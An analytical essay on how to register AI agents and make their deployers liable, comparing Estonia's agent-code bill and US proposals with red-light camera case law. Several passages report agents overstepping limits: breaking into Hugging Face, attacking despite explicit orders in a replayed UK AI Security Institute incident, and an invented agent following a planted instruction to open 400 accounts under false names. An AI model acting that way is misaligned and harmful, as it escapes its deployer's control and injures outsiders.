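In October Estonia's economy ministry allowed 12 days for comments on a draft law on AI agents. Practitioners, lawyers and state bodies criticised it, while other ministries kept quiet, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). By then the ministry had dropped companies from the first stage. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that only individuals could register, with one agent each, and that the government would review the results before going further. The economy minister,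 Liina Vahtras, said the codes would let people distinguish themselves from software acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, leaving the decision to parliament. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes the bill as an amendment to the Public Information Act. According to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026), it is meant to show whether a person or an agent acted and to make the agent's actions secure, verifiable and attributable to a particular person. Tying actions to a person in this way is thin identity, and the bill largely avoids thick identity by limiting each person to one agent.

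A code is of little use until the services an agent visits can check it. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* is a separate €1 million project on how public services should do this. It treats reading information, taking an action and signing a document as different permissions, so an agent allowed to fetch a tax record is not necessarily allowed to file a return. The project runs until April 2028 and includes a trial of one complete service.

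The four schemes would give the ticket seller quite different starting points:

| Scheme | What the seller would see | How the seller could reach the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise identifier | A code without a name, if the agent shows one | A request to the registry, perhaps through a court |
| A-corp | A certificate that identifies a company | The record of the company's owners |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | A registered provider, if the seller is large enough for the law to apply | The provider's records, probably through the FTC or a court |
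| Estonia's agent code | Nothing at first, because companies can't register | The state register, if it later admits companies |

### Agents outside the register

Anybody can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run an agent at home. No hosting company can then check the agent's registration. Warner's June draft covers this person, because it counts a user who runs an agent for themselves as a provider, but nobody would notice the missing registration until the agent needed something from somebody else.

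Supporters of registers rely on companies and agents needing access that others can refuse. Arbel and colleagues, discussing companies that might move to lenient countries, suggest that governments could impose conditions on access to American markets and computing power. This should work fairly well for an agent that buys tickets, because it needs a seller and a means of payment. It would do less against an agent that publishes an attack on a small website, and less still against a break-in. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited weaknesses in its systems, so checking those who requested access would not have stopped them.

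Even a registered agent's credentials can be stolen, since a bare code is as easy to copy as the characters on a number plate. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments on the October draft and called it incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that besides a code, an agent would need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as an Estonian ID card. He warned that giving broad powers to agents with weaker protection could make the whole system less secure.

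Strong signatures would make it much harder for a stranger to impersonate the firm's agent. They wouldn't help against a planted instruction, because the real agent would sign the purchases with the firm's real key. Estonia's original idea of limited powers would help more here. If the key had allowed only ten purchases a night, the other 390 would have failed no matter who was behind them. The firm could also revoke the key in the morning, but the ten tickets would already be gone.

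Privacy is harder to settle, because a register of agents could become a record of what their owners read, buy and ask about. Pseudonyms and sealed names reduce that risk, but the A-corp puts changes of ownership on a public record. Unlike number plates, which require nothing of pedestrians, registration would also affect people who use no agents. To refuse unregistered agents, a website must be able to tell them from humans, and Hadfield and colleagues accept that some people would have to prove that they are not AIs.

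The burden of registration depends heavily on who has to register. Under Warner's draft, a hobbyist with one shopping agent would have to register with a federal agency and keep real-time records, much as a large company would. Self-attestation would be easier, but it would remove most of the checking that makes a number plate reliable. Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more identification only as the stakes rise, so an agent might need none for a small purchase but would have to identify itself to open a bank account, rent AI chips or order biological materials. This seems the better approach for small users, though it would leave many minor harms untraceable.

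### What an unregistered agent would meet

There is no general register of agents yet, so a website can't refuse an agent for being unregistered. It can require a login or block traffic that looks automated. More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to Cloudflare figures cited by Hadfield and colleagues. Blocking all of it would be crude, because some comes from search engines that website operators want.

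Warner's draft would give large platforms a clear right to turn away an agent whose provider had not registered. A platform that refused a registered provider's agent on security or privacy grounds would have to explain why to the provider and the FTC. The provider could appeal and, under the June text, would have 14 days to fix the problem. But the bill covers agents that connect through a separate interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user. The platform might therefore never check whether that agent's provider had registered.

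Banks would be harder to evade because they already have to verify their customers' identities. An agent can open an account only through a person or company, or by using a false identity. Arbel and colleagues would also make registration compulsory in areas such as finance and healthcare. They expect businesses in other areas to prefer agents they could sue through an A-corp. Hadfield and colleagues discuss limits on what kinds of payments an agent may make and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

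They also see the risk that strict rules would push agents towards cryptocurrency, where an agent can open a wallet without showing identification and nobody can easily reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train models to refuse such payments unless a human has explicitly approved them. But someone running an open-weight model at home could remove that refusal with further training.

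## Can the law make the owner pay no matter who was driving?

Once an authority has traced a car or an agent to its owner, the simplest rule it can apply is strict owner liability, which makes the owner pay no matter who was driving. American federal courts have allowed this for small traffic fines. The leading decision, *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009), concerned a $90 red-light ticket. The court's reasoning relied partly on facts about cars and cameras that may not hold for agents.

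### The Chicago ordinance

Chicago began installing cameras in 2003 to photograph cars that ran red lights or made illegal turns. Its ordinance fined the owner $90 regardless of who was driving. Owners could avoid the fine by showing that someone had stolen the car or its plates, or that they had sold the car. If a manufacturer or dealer had leased out the car, or the city had the lease on file, the customer owed the fine instead of the leasing company.

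Several owners who said someone else had been driving sued the city under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection. They lost in the trial court and again on appeal, in an opinion by Chief Judge Easterbrook.

The owners relied on substantive due process, a doctrine that protects fundamental rights however fair the government's procedures are. Easterbrook called this argument "a dud" because the doctrine covers only fundamental rights, and nobody has a fundamental right to run a red light or to avoid a camera on a public street. The Supreme Court had also never treated a property interest as small as $90 as fundamental. The owners answered that an arbitrary law should fail even if it touches no fundamental right, but they could not cite a Supreme Court decision that supported this.

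An arbitrary law can still fail the rational-basis test, which applies to all legislation but requires only a reasonable link between the law and a legitimate aim. Easterbrook thought Chicago's law passed easily. A camera reliably shows which car ran the light but is less likely to show the driver. If owners could avoid the fine by saying a friend or child was driving, the city would find it almost impossible to prove otherwise. Fining owners makes enforcement cheaper and catches more offences. It should also make owners more careful about lending their cars, and they can often get the money back from the driver.

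Easterbrook cited no data for these effects, and the test did not require any. His opinion shows only that a city may reasonably believe these things about owners, not that they are true. Letizia (2009), in *The Seventh Circuit Gives the Green Light to Red Light Cameras*, agreed with the result but found the court's analysis too brief.

Some owners have little control over their cars. The plaintiffs gave the examples of a parent in California whose child drives the family car at college in Chicago, and a divorced spouse under a court order to provide a car. Easterbrook accepted that such cases occur but left legislators to decide whether exceptions were worth the trouble. He also left state courts to decide whether Illinois law, which fines drivers for moving violations, allowed the city to fine owners. A rule that satisfies the federal constitution can still fail under state law, as Minneapolis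 had found two years earlier.

Chicago made owners responsible for other drivers' violations, but an owner did not have to pay if no violation had occurred. The city told the court that owners could still raise the usual traffic defences at the hearing, such as an obscured signal or giving way to an ambulance.

### A $600 car, four tenants and a late tax return

Easterbrook cited three Supreme Court decisions to show that the law often penalises people who are not at fault. The decisions support him to different degrees.

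Tina Bennis owned a car jointly with her husband. Detroit police found him in it with a prostitute, and Michigan confiscated the car as a public nuisance. In *Bennis v. Michigan*, Chief Justice Rehnquist (1996) held for a five-to-four majority that she had no constitutional right to her share, even though she had not known what her husband would do. One reason was that confiscation deters misuse. Another, taken from a 1926 case, was that it spares the state from investigating whether an apparently innocent owner was colluding with the wrongdoer. Easterbrook makes much the same point about owners who blame their friends.

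The stakes in *Bennis* were low. The couple had bought the car for $600 and owned another. The trial judge could have given Tina Bennis half the sale proceeds but declined because almost nothing would remain after costs. Even so, Rehnquist admitted that her complaint of unfairness had "considerable appeal". Justice Clarence Thomas, who voted with the majority, warned that states could misuse forfeiture as "a roulette wheel" to raise money from innocent owners.

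The second case concerned four public housing tenants in Oakland. As LexPlug's *Department of Housing & Urban Development v. Rucker* recounts, the grandsons of two tenants had smoked marijuana in the car park, and Pearlie Rucker's daughter had cocaine three blocks from home. The Supreme Court allowed eviction whether or not the tenant knew about the drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *No-fault Eviction of Public Housing Tenants for Illegal Drug Use* (2002) quotes the Court's reasoning that a tenant who cannot control drug crime in the household is a threat to other residents.

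*Rucker* is the weakest of the three as support for owner fines. Dorf (2002), in *How a Recent, Unanimous Supreme Court Public Housing Decision "Exiles Compassion"*, objected that the ruling reached even tenants who had done everything they could to keep drugs out. The threat of eviction can't make those tenants more careful, though evicting them may still protect the neighbours. A camera fine doesn't protect anyone in that way, because the same driver can take the same car out again the next day. The housing authority was also a landlord enforcing a lease, whereas Chicago had no contract with its car owners.

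The third case is the closest to delegating a job to an AI agent. Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's will, hired a lawyer to file the estate's tax return. The lawyer's office left the deadline off its calendar and filed the return three months late, and the tax authority added a penalty of $17,124.45. In *United States v. Boyle*, Chief Justice Burger (1985) held for a unanimous court that relying on the lawyer did not excuse the late filing. The duty stayed with Boyle because anyone can find out a deadline and check that somebody has met it.

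The tax return in *Boyle* was late, though Easterbrook described it as false. The difference matters because Burger wrote that taxpayers may reasonably rely on a lawyer's or accountant's advice about whether they owe tax, since most of them could not spot a mistake in it. Applied to agents, this rule would hold a deployer responsible for simple duties it could easily check, but would be more lenient where the deployer had to trust an expert system. The ticket-resale firm in the invented case can understand a ban on accounts in false names as well as Boyle could understand a deadline. It would have a better excuse if the agent had misread a complicated tax rule on resales.

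The rule about deadlines still applies to electronic filing. According to The Tax Adviser's *Reliance on preparer is not reasonable cause for late filing* (2019), a federal district court applied *Boyle* to a couple who had relied on a professional to file their return electronically.

### Parking tickets and limited defences

Missouri's courts had accepted similar rules for parked cars long before Chicago installed cameras. In *City of St. Louis v. Cook* (1949), the Missouri Supreme Court considered an ordinance that treated an illegally parked car as evidence that its registered owner "committed or authorized" the violation. The court found this reasonable and upheld Fernand Cook's conviction. The word "authorized" made the rule broader than a presumption that the owner drove, because it also covered an owner who had let somebody else take the car.

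In *City of Kansas City v. Hertz Corporation* (1973), the Missouri Supreme Court considered a Kansas City ordinance that presumed the driver had the owner's consent and the registration was correct. Unless the owner rebutted this, the owner was liable for the parking violation. On that reading, a rental company could not escape liability by proving that a customer had parked the car, since the customer had its consent. An owner could still escape liability by showing that the car had been stolen or that the register was wrong.

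Lakemoor, a village in Illinois, charged owners $100 for red-light violations and let them raise only the defences on its list. Some owners wanted to argue that their notices cited the wrong part of the village code, but the list did not include that defence. In *Knutson v. Village of Lakemoor*, Judge Manion (2019), writing for the same appeals court that had decided *Idris*, rejected their claim.

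This was a claim about procedural due process, which concerns whether the hearing is fair, not whether the government may impose the fine. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk that the procedure will produce a wrong result, and the government's interest, including its costs. Manion wrote, "Less process is due where less is at stake," and the owners stood to lose $100. The missing citation had nothing to do with whether a car had run a red light, so excluding it as a defence created no risk of fining the wrong person, and a shorter list of defences saved money.

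*Knutson* is weaker support for strict owner liability than it may appear, because Manion stressed that owners could still raise defences that bore on culpability, such as having leased the car to someone else. But he also relied on an earlier case about unpaid road tolls, in which the court had let the authority refuse evidence that the driver did not know about the violation. That evidence was irrelevant because the offence did not require knowledge. A legislature can therefore limit the evidence a hearing must consider by removing elements, such as knowledge, from the offence.

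### When a borrowed car injures somebody

The ticket seller in the invented case also wants compensation for its $30,000 loss, which fines do not provide. Under the usual American rule, a car owner who lends the car is not liable for the borrower's bad driving unless the owner was careless, for example by handing the keys to someone who was drunk.

Some states have changed this by statute. Michigan makes owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with their consent, and Rehnquist cited that law in *Bennis* as another way to encourage care. New York's vehicle law has a similar rule that covers express and implied permission. Under these statutes, the injured person must still prove that the driver was negligent, but does not have to prove that the owner did anything wrong.

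Florida's courts created an even broader rule without a statute. In 1920 the state's supreme court classed the car as a "dangerous instrumentality", something so risky that its owner is liable for how others use it. An owner who willingly lends a car is liable for the borrower's negligence, even if the borrower ignores the owner's instructions, unless the borrower does something close to stealing it. The legislature later capped a private owner's liability for lending a car at $100,000 for one person's injuries, $300,000 for all injuries in an accident and $50,000 for property damage. If the driver has too little insurance, the owner may owe up to $500,000 more for economic losses.

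In 2005, Congress passed the Graves Amendment, which overrides state laws that make companies in the business of renting or leasing vehicles liable for harm merely because they own the vehicle. The protection does not apply if the company was itself negligent or committed a crime, so a company that rents out a car it knows has faulty brakes can still be liable.

The Graves Amendment's protection for car rental companies would be harder to justify for companies that host agents, even though a deployer may look like a rental customer. A rental company supplies only the car, and the customer supplies the driver. An agent's provider supplies something closer to both, and may keep changing how the agent behaves after the customer has started using it.

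Florida's rule is a better model for deployers, because a borrower who ignores the owner's instructions is much like an agent that goes beyond its task. But the rule still requires a negligent driver, and when an agent opens 400 accounts in one night, there may be no negligent human in the driver's role.

### Can a deployer do what a car owner can?

Easterbrook expected fines to make owners more careful about lending their cars. Deployers can also take precautions. The ticket firm could limit the number of accounts its agent opens, require approval for spending above a certain amount, or run the agent only when somebody is at work. Some of these precautions are more reliable than anything a car owner can do, because software can enforce a spending limit, whereas a parent at home has no way to keep a child from speeding.

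Instructions are less reliable. In the simulated replay of the UK AI Security Institute incident, an explicit order not to attack greatly reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them. A deployer also knows less about an agent than most car owners know about a friend who borrows their car, especially after the developer updates the model. A penalty may therefore encourage firms to restrict what their agents can do, but it is less likely to help them choose a safe agent.

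Getting the money back is harder still. A car owner who pays a $90 fine usually knows the driver and can refuse to lend the car again. The ticket firm could try to recover from a dishonest employee, but it would have little hope of finding a stranger who planted an instruction. If the fault lay in the model, the firm would have to claim against the provider or developer under a contract it probably did not negotiate. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability, often to what the customer paid over the previous year. If the firm paid $200 a month, it could recover at most $2,400 of the $70,000 it owed in penalties and compensation under such a limit.

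Such a limit normally binds only the parties to the contract. The ticket seller never agreed to the limit, so it could sue the developer directly if it could prove a case. Making the deployer pay first could therefore leave the loss with the deployer even when another company was better placed to prevent it.

Lack of proof is a weaker reason to make the owner pay for agents than for cars. The software that runs an agent can record its instructions, the pages it read and every action it took. If the firm blames a planted instruction, an investigator can look for it in the logs. A city has no comparable way to check an owner's claim that a cousin was driving, because a camera may record nothing about the driver.

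Logs do have gaps. A hobbyist may keep none, a dishonest firm may delete them, and a complete record of actions may not show why a model took them. In the matplotlib case, the operator could not say when a crucial line was added to the agent's personality file. These problems justify requiring deployers to keep and produce logs, and perhaps making them pay if they don't, but they don't justify Chicago's rule that it makes no difference who was driving. Strict liability could even give deployers less reason to keep good logs, because the logs would no longer help them avoid the penalty, only recover the money from someone else.

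### Strict liability or ordinary care?

Legal scholars disagree about whether deployers should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) argues for strict liability through *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers vicariously liable for their employees. Lior treats the AI agent as the subordinate and the human or company that controls it as the principal.

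Lior's case is mainly practical. An AI agent has no money, so the victim needs someone else to pay. The principal can choose, train and monitor the agent, and can buy insurance. Strict liability also affects both how carefully and how much a principal uses an agent. A firm that pays only when it is careless has little reason to stop running a risky agent overnight, as long as it takes care. If it must pay for every loss, it will weigh those losses against the profit from running the agent.

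Employers can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting on private business. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) rejects this defence for AI, even when an agent pursues its task in a way nobody intended, because an agent exists only to carry out the tasks people give it. This is a sensible policy, since otherwise a deployer could avoid liability whenever its agent did something surprising. But it is less convincing as a description of agents. An agent that follows an instruction planted by a stranger is doing the stranger's task, and it is not obvious why that should count as the deployer's business.

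Identifying the principal is also difficult. Lior defines the principal as whoever can best influence the agent through monitoring, supervision and guidance, and there may be several. In one example, a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping centre's car park. The shopping centre is probably the principal because it owns the robot and sets its route. If the designer knew the robot was malfunctioning and failed to update the software, the designer is liable too. In a later article, Lior proposes letting the victim collect the full amount from any of the principals, which would help the ticket seller if the firm had no money.

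*AI Agents are not ready* treats having several principals as a reason not to use agency law at all. It points out that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Lior's joint liability works for the victim, but it leaves the companies to argue afterwards about how to share the cost.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, prefers to hold deployers liable for negligence and considers the discussion of vicarious liability misplaced. The paper argues that AI agents resemble ordinary products in most legally relevant ways, and that deployers should owe more care the more they know about the system. A doctor who understands the error rate of a simple diagnostic tool should face a standard close to strict liability, while someone using a very complex system should face a lower one because they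 can't make such an informed choice.

Negligence law commonly compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the ticket firm's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing the seller's $30,000 loss, an expected loss of $1,500 a year. If a limit on new accounts cost $500 a year and removed most of that risk, the firm would be negligent not to set one. It would not have to pay a night supervisor $60,000. If the firm set the limit and the loss happened anyway, the seller would bear it under negligence law, but the firm would pay under Lior's rule.

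In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Herbosch (2025) argues for being stricter with developers, because they are usually best placed to reduce the risk through training and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. But American product liability law often treats bad AI output as a design defect, so the victim has to show that the developer could reasonably have made the system safer. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect instead, which would make developers strictly liable for it. That still might not help the ticket seller, because product liability does not normally cover purely financial losses.

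The two scholars agree more than their labels suggest. Herbosch accepts that bystanders who can't protect themselves have a strong claim to strict liability, but considers it too inflexible for deployers. The scholars disagree most about a careful deployer whose agent harms an outsider. The outsider deserves more sympathy than that deployer, having taken no part in the decision to run the agent and gained nothing from it.

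### A wrong without a wrongdoer

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong because the law currently places no duties on it. If the agent has breached no duty, its principal cannot be held liable under *respondeat superior*.

Courts could get around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have acted unlawfully. O'Keefe accepts that this is possible but expects it to become harder as agents do things no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses agency law as a guide to who should be liable when an agent exceeds its authority, but warns against treating software as equivalent to a human agent.

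Lior answers that the principal is directly liable, so nobody has to show first that the agent was liable. This meets the objection but creates an insurance problem. Lior notes that a principal can insure against vicarious liability but not against some forms of direct liability for an agent's acts. If insurers treated liability for harm by AI agents as one of those forms, the principal would lose one of the main advantages Lior's argument relies on.

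Chicago's ordinance avoids the difficulty because it defines the violation by what the car did. The city only has to show that the car entered the junction on red, not that the driver was careless. A legislature could similarly make the deployer pay a penalty whenever its agent opens an account under a false name. This works for acts that are easy to define in advance, but it would work much less well for a blog post that may be defamatory or a trade that may be reckless, where the wrong depends on context or on somebody's state of mind.

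### From $90 to $70,000

Easterbrook mentioned the size of the fine when he rejected the claim to a fundamental right, but the rational-basis test has no dollar limit. A larger penalty would not make opening ticket accounts a fundamental right. The firm would probably lose if it argued only that the Constitution forbids any penalty without fault.

It would have better arguments about procedure and proportion. Under the approach Manion used, a $40,000 penalty calls for a more careful hearing than a $100 one, especially if the authority wants to exclude evidence about who or what caused the violation. The Eighth Amendment also forbids excessive fines, and Rehnquist acknowledged in *Bennis* that the Supreme Court had applied this limit to forfeitures that serve partly as punishment. A court might well find $40,000 excessive for a firm that had taken every sensible precaution.

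The examples of liability for other people's conduct that involve larger sums also leave more room for excuses or judgment:

| Case or rule | Amount at stake | What could still help the person charged |
|---|---|---|
| *Idris* | $90 | Theft, sale, or an ordinary traffic defence |
| *Knutson* | $100 | A listed defence, such as having leased out the car |
| *Bennis* | A share in a $600 car | The trial judge's discretion over the proceeds |
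| *Boyle* | $17,124.45 | A reasonable cause other than reliance on the lawyer |
| Florida's rule for lent cars | Up to $100,000 for one person's injuries, and sometimes more | Proof that the driver was not negligent, or something close to theft |

*Boyle* shows that a penalty for someone else's failure can be large. But the tax law excused people who had taken ordinary care and still could not file on time, and Burger suggested that illness and postal delays would often qualify. Chicago's ordinance had no such general excuse. A legislature that relied on *Boyle* to justify large penalties for deployers would have reason to copy the excuse too.

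Small fines can also add up quickly when an agent is involved. The invented penalty is $100 per account, about the same as a camera fine, but the agent broke the rule 400 times before anyone woke up. A car can run only a limited number of red lights in a night, and someone has to be in it each time. A legislature could cap the total for one incident, much as Florida caps what a private owner who lends a car can owe. But if it put the same cap on compensation, the seller would bear any loss above it.

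## Can the law presume that the owner did it or allowed it?

A law can also keep the driver responsible and presume that the owner was driving. Courts have struck down camera laws with such a presumption, even though it lets an owner who was not driving say so. Chicago's stricter rule, which makes the owner pay no matter who drove, survived in *Idris*. The outcomes differ because the laws define the offence differently. If the offence is owning a car that ran a red light, the authority has to prove only the ownership and the violation. But if the offence is driving the car, the authority also has to prove who drove it, and a presumption can excuse it from doing so.

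### How far one fact can prove another

In a civil case, the law may presume one fact from proof of another only if there is "some rational connection" between them. A presumption fails this test if the connection is so weak that the rule is arbitrary. The US Supreme Court set the test in *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910), which concerned a Mississippi law that presumed a railway had been careless if one of its trains injured somebody. The Court upheld the law and noted that the railway only had to produce some evidence in reply.

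Criminal cases require a closer connection between the proved fact and the presumed one. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police found guns in a car carrying four people, and New York law let the jury infer that all four possessed them. The Supreme Court of Missouri described the *Allen* test in *City of Moline Acres v. Brennan* (2015), a speed-camera case, as whether the presumed fact is "more likely than not to flow from" the proved one. That was enough in *Allen* because the jury could reject the inference and had other evidence to consider. If a prosecutor relies on a presumption alone, the proved fact must be strong enough to show guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

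In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a homicide case, the trial judge told the jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors could have taken this to mean that the defendant had to prove a lack of intent. The Supreme Court held the instruction unconstitutional because prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt and can't shift the burden of persuasion to the defendant.

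According to the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Tupper v. City of St. Louis* (2015), the US Supreme Court has not expressly decided whether a criminal law may shift only the burden of producing evidence to the defendant. In a civil case, a judge can rule against a party that produces no evidence, but no judge can order a jury to convict, so a jury may still acquit a defendant who produces none.

### Who was probably driving?

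Suppose an owner makes 70% of the trips in a car, and a camera photographs the car running a red light. If everyone who uses the car is equally likely to run a red light on any given trip, there is a 70% chance that the owner was driving. That is more likely than not, but well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If courts convicted 100 such owners on this evidence alone, about 30 would be innocent.

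If three people use the car equally, the chance that the owner was driving is one in three. The owner is still much more likely than a stranger to have been driving, so a court might find the rational connection that civil cases require. But the presumption would be wrong twice as often as right, so it would fail the criminal test.

The owner's share of trips can also overstate the chance that the owner ran the red light. Suppose the owner makes 70% of the trips, and a teenage son makes the other 30% but runs red lights three times as often per trip. For every 70 red lights the owner runs, the son runs 90 (30 × 3), so the chance that the owner was driving is 70 in 160, or 44%.

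A legislature has to write one rule for all households. If 80% of the cars caught on camera belong to owners who make 70% of the trips, and the rest belong to owners who share equally with two others, the presumption will be right about 63% of the time. In *Allen*, the Court judged presumptions that a jury must follow by how accurate they are in the general run of cases. By that measure, the presumption could pass the "more likely than not" test even though it would usually be wrong about the owners who share equally. Those owners most need a realistic way to rebut it.

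### The St. Louis ordinance

St. Louis passed its red-light camera ordinance in 2005. Once the city had proved that a car broke a traffic rule and that the defendant owned it, the ordinance presumed that the owner had been driving. The cameras photographed only the back of the car. A contractor's employees watched the videos and looked up the plates, and a police officer then decided whether there was probable cause for a notice.

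Sarah Tupper and Sandra Thurmond each received two notices to pay $100. They admitted they owned the cars and that the cars had run red lights. The Supreme Court of Missouri still ruled in their favour in August 2015, because the ordinance required owners to prove they had not been driving.

The judges applied the criminal rules rather than the civil ones because of how Missouri prosecutes ordinance violations and because of the penalty. Missouri treats these prosecutions as quasi-criminal, meaning that they are civil in name but carry some of the protections of a criminal trial. A prosecutor brings the case, the accused enters a plea and has a right to a lawyer, and the city must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. As for the penalty, the judges thought many people would not regard $100 as a small fine, and a conviction for running a red light also added two points to the driver's licence.

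The size of the fine was the weakest of these reasons. The judges compared it with the $20 fine in a case that their 1973 parking decision, *Hertz*, had relied on. But prices rose more than fivefold between 1973 and 2015, so $20 in 1973 was worth about $100 in 2015. The licence points were a better reason to treat the offence as more serious than illegal parking, because a driver with enough points can lose their licence.

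St. Louis argued that its presumption shifted only the burden of production. The ordinance did not state how much evidence an owner needed to rebut the presumption, so the judges looked at another clause. Under that clause, an owner who had not been driving could submit a sworn statement before the hearing or testify at it. If the owner supplied "satisfactory evidence", the court or the city's lawyers could end the prosecution. The judges concluded that the owner had to convince the court, so the burden of persuasion had shifted and *Sandstrom* applied.

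This reading is open to question, because the clause could have just let the city drop weak cases early. On the same day, in *Moline Acres*, the court interpreted another city's affidavit procedure that way, as a chance to persuade the prosecutor not to file a charge, unrelated to the burden of proof at trial. The procedures differed in that St. Louis owners could also use theirs in court. Still, the judges reached opposite conclusions about two similar clauses, so a legislature that wants to shift only the burden of production should say so in the text.

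*Tupper* did not ban red-light cameras. The judges suggested that a city could photograph the driver and use the picture as evidence. Judge George Draper agreed that the St. Louis ordinance was invalid but was less sure about this alternative. He thought that the St. Peters ordinance, under which drivers were photographed, also contained an implied presumption. According to the City of St. Louis' *Missouri Supreme Court Deems St. Louis Red Light Safety Camera Ordinance Invalid* (2015), cameras remained lawful after the ruling, but cities would need stronger proof. A later survey on the website of NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, found that the city of Hannibal still had red-light cameras at four intersections because the rulings had not affected its ordinance.

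### Permission to drive and permission to speed

The city of Moline Acres charged owners with permitting their cars to speed, which avoided the question of who was driving. In July 2012 a camera photographed Charles Brennan's car going 56 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the city sent him a notice to pay $124.

The city insisted that it was punishing owners for giving permission, not drivers for speeding. The Supreme Court of Missouri called this a fiction but accepted it. The city therefore didn't have to prove who was driving, but it did have to prove that Brennan had given the driver specific permission to exceed the speed limit. Its only evidence of that was Brennan's ownership of the car.

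The judges were willing to assume that whoever was driving a car probably had the owner's permission to use it. But they found no rational connection between owning a car and giving the driver specific permission to speed. Most people who lend a car expect the borrower to obey the law, or don't discuss it at all.

The earlier example shows how weak the inference is. In it, the owner makes 70% of the trips and other people make 30%. The city accepted that the ordinance did not cover owners who were driving themselves, so only the 30% can involve this offence. If one borrower in 20 has the owner's permission to speed, the owner has committed the offence in only 1.5% of the cases on camera. Even if half of all borrowers had permission, the figure would be only 15%.

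The city also argued that the criminal rules did not apply, because the ordinance labeled the fine civil and nobody could go to prison. The judges held that the presumption failed the civil test as well. They added that a legislature could not even let a court choose whether to draw the inference. A lower standard of proof or a lighter burden on the owner would therefore not have saved this presumption. *Cook* and *Hertz* did not help the city, because neither parking ordinance required proof of such specific permission.

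Chief Justice Patricia Breckenridge dissented, pointing out that the city had claimed only that ownership implied permission to operate the car, not necessarily permission to speed. This may be a fairer account of the city's argument, but it would not have helped the city prove its case, because presuming that the owner let someone drive the car does not prove that the owner let them speed.

The court invalidated the ordinance because of how the city collected the money. The notice asked owners to pay the city directly if they wanted to avoid a charge, with no court involved and no mention of their right to a trial. Judge Paul Wilson, who wrote the opinion, compared these payments to ransom. The unconstitutional presumption alone would not have invalidated the ordinance, because the city could still have charged owners if it had real evidence of permission.

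Judge Draper agreed with the result and described a parent with two teenage drivers. The parent could quickly collect enough points to lose their licence while the teenagers kept driving. This is an objection to punishing owners for other people's driving, whether through a presumption or strict liability.

### What *Kuhlman* decided

In the Minneapolis red-light case, *State v. Kuhlman* (2007), the Minnesota Supreme Court decided only whether the city's ordinance conflicted with state law, a question Justice Hanson described as "very narrow". Many people nevertheless regard the case as a ruling about constitutional rights. The judges in *Tupper* cited it as one, and MPR News headlined its report on the day of the decision *Supreme Court rules PhotoCop unconstitutional* (2007).

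A camera photographed Daniel Kuhlman's car running a red light in August 2005. Kuhlman argued that the ordinance conflicted with state law and violated owners' right to due process. The trial court dismissed the charge because of the conflict with state law, without considering due process, and both higher courts agreed with the result.

Minnesota law required traffic rules to be uniform across the state. It held drivers responsible for running red lights, and owners only if they required or knowingly permitted the violation. Minneapolis had therefore created a new liability that applied only inside the city. Hanson wrote that if every city could do this, the uniformity rule would be meaningless.

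The presumption that the owner was driving caused a separate conflict. The standard of proof came from state law rather than the Constitution, although Hanson wrote that the presumption removed the presumption of innocence and shifted the burden of proof. In a 1959 drunk-driving case, the same court had held that cities must give defendants the same protections as the state does when it prosecutes the same conduct. Minnesota's rules of criminal procedure required proof beyond reasonable doubt for petty misdemeanors, so a city could not require less.

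A state legislature can remove a conflict between a local rule and state law, like the one in *Kuhlman*, by changing the state law, as Minnesota did in 2024 when it authorised the camera pilot, but it can't remove a conflict with the federal Constitution. *Kuhlman* is therefore weak evidence that a state or national presumption about AI agents would fail. It is more useful as a warning to cities, since a local rule for deployers could be invalid simply because state law already covers the subject.

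### The Florida order of March 2026

In early March 2026 Steven DeLuca, a judge in Broward County, Florida, dismissed Kayla McFadden's red-light ticket and held that part of the state's camera law violated due process. Under that law an owner can pay, contest the ticket in court, or submit a sworn statement identifying the driver. DeLuca found that the law "impermissibly shifts the burden of proof to the accused", according to Mid Bay News' *This Bombshell Ruling Could End Red Light Cameras in Florida*.

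DeLuca's reasoning resembles that in *Tupper*. The Orlando television station WFTV reported that the order called red-light cases quasi-criminal and required the government to prove beyond reasonable doubt who was driving. But the penalty was lighter than in St. Louis, because Florida generally adds no points to the licence of an owner who pays on time. The two points added in St. Louis had helped persuade the judges there to apply the criminal rules.

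DeLuca treated the lack of points as another fault in the law, because it meant the state never identified the real violator and persistent offenders could avoid the points system by paying. That is a reasonable objection to the policy but a poor reason to apply the criminal rules, because the absence of points makes the case less like a criminal one. The order's stronger argument is that Florida requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for traffic infractions, so it is hard to justify making the owner disprove the main fact in dispute.

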